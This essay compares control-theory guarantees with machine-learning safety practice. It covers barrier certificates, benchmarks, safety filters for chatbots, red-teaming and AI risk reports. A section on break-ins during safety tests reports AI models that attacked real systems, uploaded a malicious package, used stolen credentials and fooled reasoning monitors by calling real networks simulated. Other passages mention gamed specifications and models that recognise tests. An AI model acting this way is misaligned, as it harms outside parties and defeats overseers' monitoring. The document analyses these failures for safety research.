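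This answers one of the 2024 objections. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a co-author of Max Tegmark, apparently Steve Omohundro, correctly predicted that AI would reach the level of a human PhD in theorem proving by 2026. He also argued that the difficulty of verifying arbitrary programs matters little if engineers design their systems to be verifiable. Another commenter strongly supported software that carries its own proofs but found the proposals for the wider world "wildly unrealistic". That disagreement was about the models, so better theorem proving does not settle it.

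Models can be a problem even for software. The security firm Trail of Bits had AI agents build a formal model of the Miden virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, reports that this work produced 95 machine-checked proofs of correctness, and that the agents' tools as a whole found real flaws, including one that would have let an attacker steal funds. But the proofs are about the model, so if the agents had misunderstood one of the machine's instructions, a proof could be flawless and the real program still wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues mention verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out.

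Some systems do not have a model yet. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that the multi-core version of seL4, an operating-system kernel famous for its proofs, remains unverified because researchers lack adequate frameworks for reasoning about concurrent processes. Galois, a company building a benchmark with ARIA's support, criticises earlier benchmarks for using toy examples that omit such complications.

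Making proofs easier to produce therefore makes the verifier much less of an obstacle, and lets engineers verify larger systems and repeat the work after each change. It doesn't help the car with worn pads, whose proof was correct and took only two lines. Ammann writes that, as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". An automatic checker is also hard to cheat only when the specification is fixed, because an AI that writes both the specification and the proof could choose a property that is easy to prove and leaves out what matters.

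Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to help with the specification, by proposing rules, criticising them and finding cases in which two candidate rules disagree. For the car, the AI might compare "never hit the wall" with "never hit anything" and find the case in which the cyclist has stopped 5 m in front of the wall. A person still has to decide which rule was meant, and the car still needs a sensor that can detect the cyclist.

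## What counts as evidence in each field, and what each could borrow

Reviewers usually expect a control paper to prove a theorem with its assumptions stated, and a machine-learning paper to present a new method that beats earlier ones on tests other groups also use. For the braking car, a control theorist would publish h = g − v²/10 with a proof that the car can stay where h is at or above zero, while a machine-learning researcher would train a policy and report that it crashed on three test trips in a thousand, compared with twelve for the best earlier method.

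These habits explain much of the change in what "safe" means. A benchmark is limited to what a finite number of runs can measure. Those runs can easily measure an average cost, but they can't establish that a car avoids the wall for every disturbance at every future time. Researchers who needed a score therefore defined safety as something they could measure. Amo Alonso and Pavone call AI design "largely an empirical, ad hoc craft" that depends on costly trial and error.

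The demand for theorems also narrows what control theorists study. They favour systems they can prove something about, and these tend to be small, with known equations and a state that the controller can observe. Even the review by Brunke and colleagues, which covers both fields, assumes that the robot can measure its state and leaves out the problem of estimating it.

### How safe learning became a field

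In 2015 Javier García and Fernando Fernández published a survey with the first widely used classification of safe reinforcement learning methods. They separated methods that change what the learner optimises, for example by adding a constraint or a measure of risk, from methods that change how it explores, for example with advice from a teacher. Their definition covered problems in which the learner must perform reasonably well, respect safety constraints, or both, but it did not require a guarantee.

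*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set much of the agenda for AI safety research. It uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate accident risks and sorts them "according to where in the process things went wrong". One of the problems, safe exploration, is close to control theory's concern with irrecoverable states. But the scheme as a whole focuses on the designer's mistakes, such as a badly chosen objective, whereas a control engineer would start with the states the robot can reach.

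Benchmarks followed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) noted that shared test environments had spurred reinforcement learning research, but that no comprehensive set existed for safety. It introduced one made of small grid puzzles, which left out several problems, including formal verification. Safety Gym came two years later.

In 2019 researchers from both fields also started a conference, Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC), which first met at MIT. The fields had exchanged ideas before. Amo Alonso and Pavone, for example, trace backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, to a 1960 paper on optimal control. L4DC provided a regular venue for work that combines the two fields. In 2023 Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac presented a method there that uses reinforcement learning to train a robot's fallback controller against a learned adversary, in a game taken from reachability analysis.

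By the time Brunke and colleagues wrote their review, the literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand in a few years. Earlier surveys of safe learning had covered either control theory or machine learning. Brunke and colleagues wrote a single problem statement for both, in which the dynamics, the task and the constraints each have a part the designer knows beforehand and a part the system learns from data. They also released a set of simulated robots on which both fields could test their methods.

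The three-level safety scale places a limit on expected total cost at the lowest level, together with penalties. The formula that Safety Gym made standard sets such a limit, so it offers the weakest of the three kinds of safety. A common vocabulary helps readers who know the scale see this, but it doesn't require anyone to state a level in a paper's title.

Control theorists have good reason to adopt shared benchmarks. The groups that proved learned controllers stable each chose their own systems, time steps and computers, so it is hard to tell whose method is best. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, shows how to combine empirical comparison with proof. Every entrant gets the same networks and properties, and earns points for proving a property or finding a counterexample.

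### Accidents in whole organisations

System safety engineers object that both fields examine a component, whereas accidents arise in the organisation around it. Nancy Leveson of MIT has argued for decades that a complex system can fail disastrously even when every part works as designed. Roel Dobbe applied her ideas to AI in 2022.

With Deborah Raji, he had also compared the categories of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with real accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) begins with the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software did not identify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator, who was supposed to take over, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review recordings of the operators but rarely did. US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

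In control theory's terms, the operator was the fallback, and the managers had to make sure the fallback worked. A Tesla that hit a truck in Florida in 2016 also relied on its driver as the fallback. The car did not detect the truck, so it did not brake or give a warning. Investigators found that the driver had relied too much on the automation and that monitoring the driver's attention through the steering wheel was ineffective. Even a correct proof about either car's braking would have been irrelevant, because neither car recognised that it had to brake.

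In Raji and Dobbe's third case, which involved no crash, a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. Patient records were unavailable because of privacy law, so Watson learned from official guidelines and journal articles. It could not adapt when a new drug changed lung-cancer treatment based on results that included only four lung-cancer patients. No physician trusted it enough to use it on patients. A benchmark built from the same guidelines would have missed the problem.

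The criticism is correct about where many accidents start, but guarantees for components are still useful. The F-16's ground-collision system has saved pilots because it works when the pilot fails to respond. No one has written equations for a safety culture, either. Leveson's own theory borrows from control theory by treating managers and regulators as controllers who need accurate feedback. Uber had such a feedback loop on paper, but its managers did not close it.

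Safety engineers can present evidence about both the component and the organisation in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a defined environment. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, sketched one for a learning system. They argue that the system must always be in a safe configuration, changing safely to another, moving safely to a fail-safe state, or already in that state. This argument has the structure of an invariance proof, but the evidence for each claim can include tests, monitoring records and expert judgement.

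Bragg and Habli also explain that traditional methods struggle with learning systems because those methods look for component failures that engineers can identify in advance, and a learning system may behave differently tomorrow. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a related reason: people do not write a neural network's rules and cannot interpret the weights in which training stores them. Bragg and Habli therefore want monitors that detect warning signs during use. They add that too many constraints can reduce safety, because the system may have learned a safer response that its designers did not foresee.

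### A safety filter for conversations

Bajcsy and Fisac make the most detailed case for an exchange between control theory and generative AI. Generative AI has no mature way to analyse what a long interaction may lead to, and could borrow control theory's methods for analysing feedback over time. Control theory could in turn use generative AI's learned representations and rich models of human behaviour in place of its own hand-made representations and crude models of people.

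Bajcsy and Fisac start by distinguishing values, which belong in the objective, where the AI can trade them off, from needs, which are constraints that must hold at all times. The failure set contains the states in which a person is, for example, injured or financially ruined. They list four ways to specify this set: rules from the designers, common sense extracted from a language model, direct feedback such as news of a severe allergy, and inference from how a person behaves.

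The user is then the disturbance in the safety game, but can choose only from a set of actions that depends on the situation. This set is part of the operational design domain. In aircraft collision avoidance, the domain includes limits on the thrust each aircraft can apply. For a chatbot, it could exclude users who knowingly act to harm themselves, or include them, which would require the chatbot to be more cautious.

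The theorem that follows extends Hsu and colleagues' result on safety filters to every user who takes only allowed actions. It still depends on a monitor that evaluates the fallback correctly, which ReGuard's monitor often failed to do.

A more basic limit is that the theorem defines failure in terms of the AI's internal states, so it guarantees only that the AI never reaches a state in which it assesses that a failure may have occurred. Bajcsy and Fisac chose this version because a chatbot cannot observe everything that happens to a user. Their example is a racist remark whose effect the chatbot does not detect. But a chatbot that is bad at detecting harm would easily satisfy the condition.

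The set of allowed user actions is also hard to establish. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest asking a language model to generate many possible replies. As with crash-free test trips, a reaction missing from 1,000 such replies could still occur in three users in a thousand, and even that estimate assumes that the simulated users resemble real ones. Learned models can therefore give a less pessimistic bound than "people may do anything", but not a worst-case guarantee.

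Bajcsy and Fisac accept that developers will probably have to rely on statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and they expect these assurances to become stronger as models improve. That is plausible for predicting what users will do next, since better models make better simulators, but less plausible for facts that no conversation contains, such as an undisclosed illness.

### Attacks on assumptions, and misleading logs

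Machine learning also has a strong tradition of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. Finding a failure refutes a claim of safety, though failing to find one proves little. Control theorists could still use red-teaming to test the assumptions behind their proofs, which are the weakest part. A red team could test the car with worn brake pads on a wet road, and with a cyclist in front of the wall. It would soon refute the assumption that the car can brake at 5 m/s², which more work on the theorem could not do.

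Machine-learning researchers could in return state a bound on the attacks they consider, as control theorists do for disturbances. Results can depend on the type of attack. BarrierSteer, for example, did far better against standard attacks than against an adaptive one. Readers would know which attackers a result covers if it were stated as a claim such as "no attacker who can add 20 tokens and make 1,000 attempts succeeds more than once in a hundred tries." Others could then test that claim or extend the bound.

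Machine learning could also borrow a less familiar lesson from control about data. Engineers often have to fit a model to records of a system that already has a controller, and the controller's reactions can hide how the system works. Suppose a driver keeps a car slowing at a steady 2 m/s² by braking harder on downhill stretches. The slope reduces the deceleration by 0 to 1 m/s², so the driver's braking varies between 2 and 3 m/s². The records contain many levels of braking but only one deceleration, so a simple fit would show no effect from braking harder.

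Chatbot logs have the same defect, which statisticians call confounding. If a chatbot gives a helpline number mainly to distressed users, users who received the number will have worse outcomes in the logs. A world model trained on these logs could predict that the number does harm, and a safety filter based on that model would withhold the number.

Control engineers handle this problem by measuring the hidden influence, here the slope, or by adding small random changes to the controller's actions and looking only at the response to those changes. Random changes are acceptable in gentle braking or in the wording of a recipe, but they would be hard to justify in a conversation with somebody in crisis. The part of a conversational model that covers such conversations is the most important, and it may remain the hardest to fit.

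### Is agent safety a reinforcement learning problem?

*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, which the research institute Mila lists as a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a different partnership, between research on AI agent safety and reinforcement learning. An AI agent receives observations and feedback on its progress, and takes actions whose consequences may come much later, as in the standard reinforcement learning problem. The paper therefore argues that reinforcement learning researchers have studied the problems behind today's agent failures for decades, and that the field's safety literature offers tools to diagnose and address them. In return, these researchers would gain real problems that could expose gaps in their benchmarks and theory.

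Agents do face problems with a known structure, as the argument claims. They can enter doomed states, as in ReGuard's simulated shop, and developers can describe these states without inventing a new theory. However, the formulation is so general that it also fits a chess player or a new employee. Developers can use it to find methods, but it doesn't supply the cost function, state or simulator that those methods need. The methods have also had mixed results on their own benchmarks, including Safety Gym.

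Amo Alonso and Pavone see a further difficulty for any approach that relies on training, because safe behaviour depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and no training procedure can cover all of these in advance. They want feedback control while the model runs. They point out that engineers made jet engines dependable without analysing them completely, by measuring and correcting a few important quantities. The comparison is encouraging only where such quantities exist. Harm is harder to measure than an engine's temperature, because the classifier that estimates it is itself learned and may be wrong.

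Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, offer a different diagnosis. They argue that developers took the chatbot method of training a model to refuse unsafe inputs, applied it to agents that move money and delete records, and accepted the loss of capability as an "alignment tax". The two diagnoses are compatible. Reinforcement learning can describe delayed consequences, but training a model only to recognise bad requests does not teach it to take those consequences into account.

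### Break-ins during safety tests

Four incidents in 2026 provide a test of the operational design domain. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of them in July. The company found the fourth in August and published a longer assessment in September.

All four occurred in exercises built by one outside partner. The model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, and Anthropic ran the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. But a misconfiguration gave the models internet access, and they broke into real systems.

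The exercise's design domain was an isolated network, and the decision to leave off the safeguards depended on that isolation. Nobody noticed that the network was not isolated. A program outside the model could have tried to reach a public website before each run and stopped the run if it connected. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. On this evidence, a design domain is useful only if something independent of the controller checks that it holds.

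The exercises also lacked two other things that a control engineer would have demanded:

- A specification. No prompt stated which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, because it shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
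- A fallback. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Baheri and Wei's certificate assumes that an agent can always halt.

Isolation would not have covered every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. When the design domain includes a connected network, safety depends on written limits to what the model may do and on a filter that enforces them.

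The worst of the four incidents also involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

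The rule for the driver in fog implies that a model unsure whether a network is real should act only in ways that would be acceptable if it were. Mythos 5 reasoned in a similar way, but about whether its actions would succeed rather than whether they would cause harm. Anthropic found several points where the model saw signs that it was on the real internet and remarked that its next step would work either way.

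The incident also shows a weakness in guarantees about an AI's internal state. If that state represents the real environment as a simulation, the model can damage real systems without entering its own failure set. A second observer does not help if it relies on the model's account. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and these monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

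Benchmark evidence has a related problem. In a simulated replica of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test doesn't show what they would do on a real network. Anthropic has since added its first exercise that mixes signs of simulation and reality and has no permitted solution. Raji and Dobbe recommend this kind of learning from real cases.

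### A certificate and a risk report

AI developers do not publish certificates for their models. Their nearest equivalent is a risk report, such as Anthropic's detailed *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the report is 186 pages long and raises its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

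The section on misalignment rests on eight claims, most of them with a verbal grade of likelihood. It differs from the car's certificate in almost every respect:

| | Certificate for the braking car | Risk report on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The car never hits the wall | The risk of catastrophic harm is low |
| Strength | Certain if the assumptions hold | Grades such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" |
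| Assumptions | Numbers, such as braking of 5 m/s² | Judgements about training, tests and safeguards |
| Way to refute it | Measure the brakes | Weigh new evidence against the old |
| Completeness of the list of dangers | Assumed | A separate claim, with its own argument |

The risk report does better in the last row. The car's proof does not cover the cyclist, and nothing in its form prompts anyone to ask about the omission. In the report, Anthropic has to argue that its "threat modeling is sufficient", and it lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Both practices would be useful in control papers.

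The grades are harder to check. The report concludes that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four arguments that individually support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Independent weak arguments can combine into a strong one. If each cut the odds of misalignment to a third, four would cut them to 1/81 of their original value. But four arguments may be worth little more than one if they share a flaw, such as relying on tests that the model recognises and behaves well on. A certificate would have to state how the arguments depend on each other.

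Outside review can partly make up for this. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, whereas anyone can check the car's proof without such permission. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

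Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees a general problem in that companies do not make standardised claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She worries that plans for auditing have advanced faster than the science.

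Developers cannot prove a whole risk report, but they could borrow the form of a certificate for parts of it. For example, "Monitoring is likely to mitigate harm" is hard to refute, so a report could instead state that "the monitor detects at least 95 per cent of planted sabotage attempts, and covers every internal use of the model". An auditor could measure both the detection rate and the coverage, and the company could tell when the claim no longer held.

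Such expiry conditions matter because Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. A car that cannot exceed 17 m/s can always stop within 30 m, however badly it has been driven, but that argument no longer holds once someone fits a larger engine. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.
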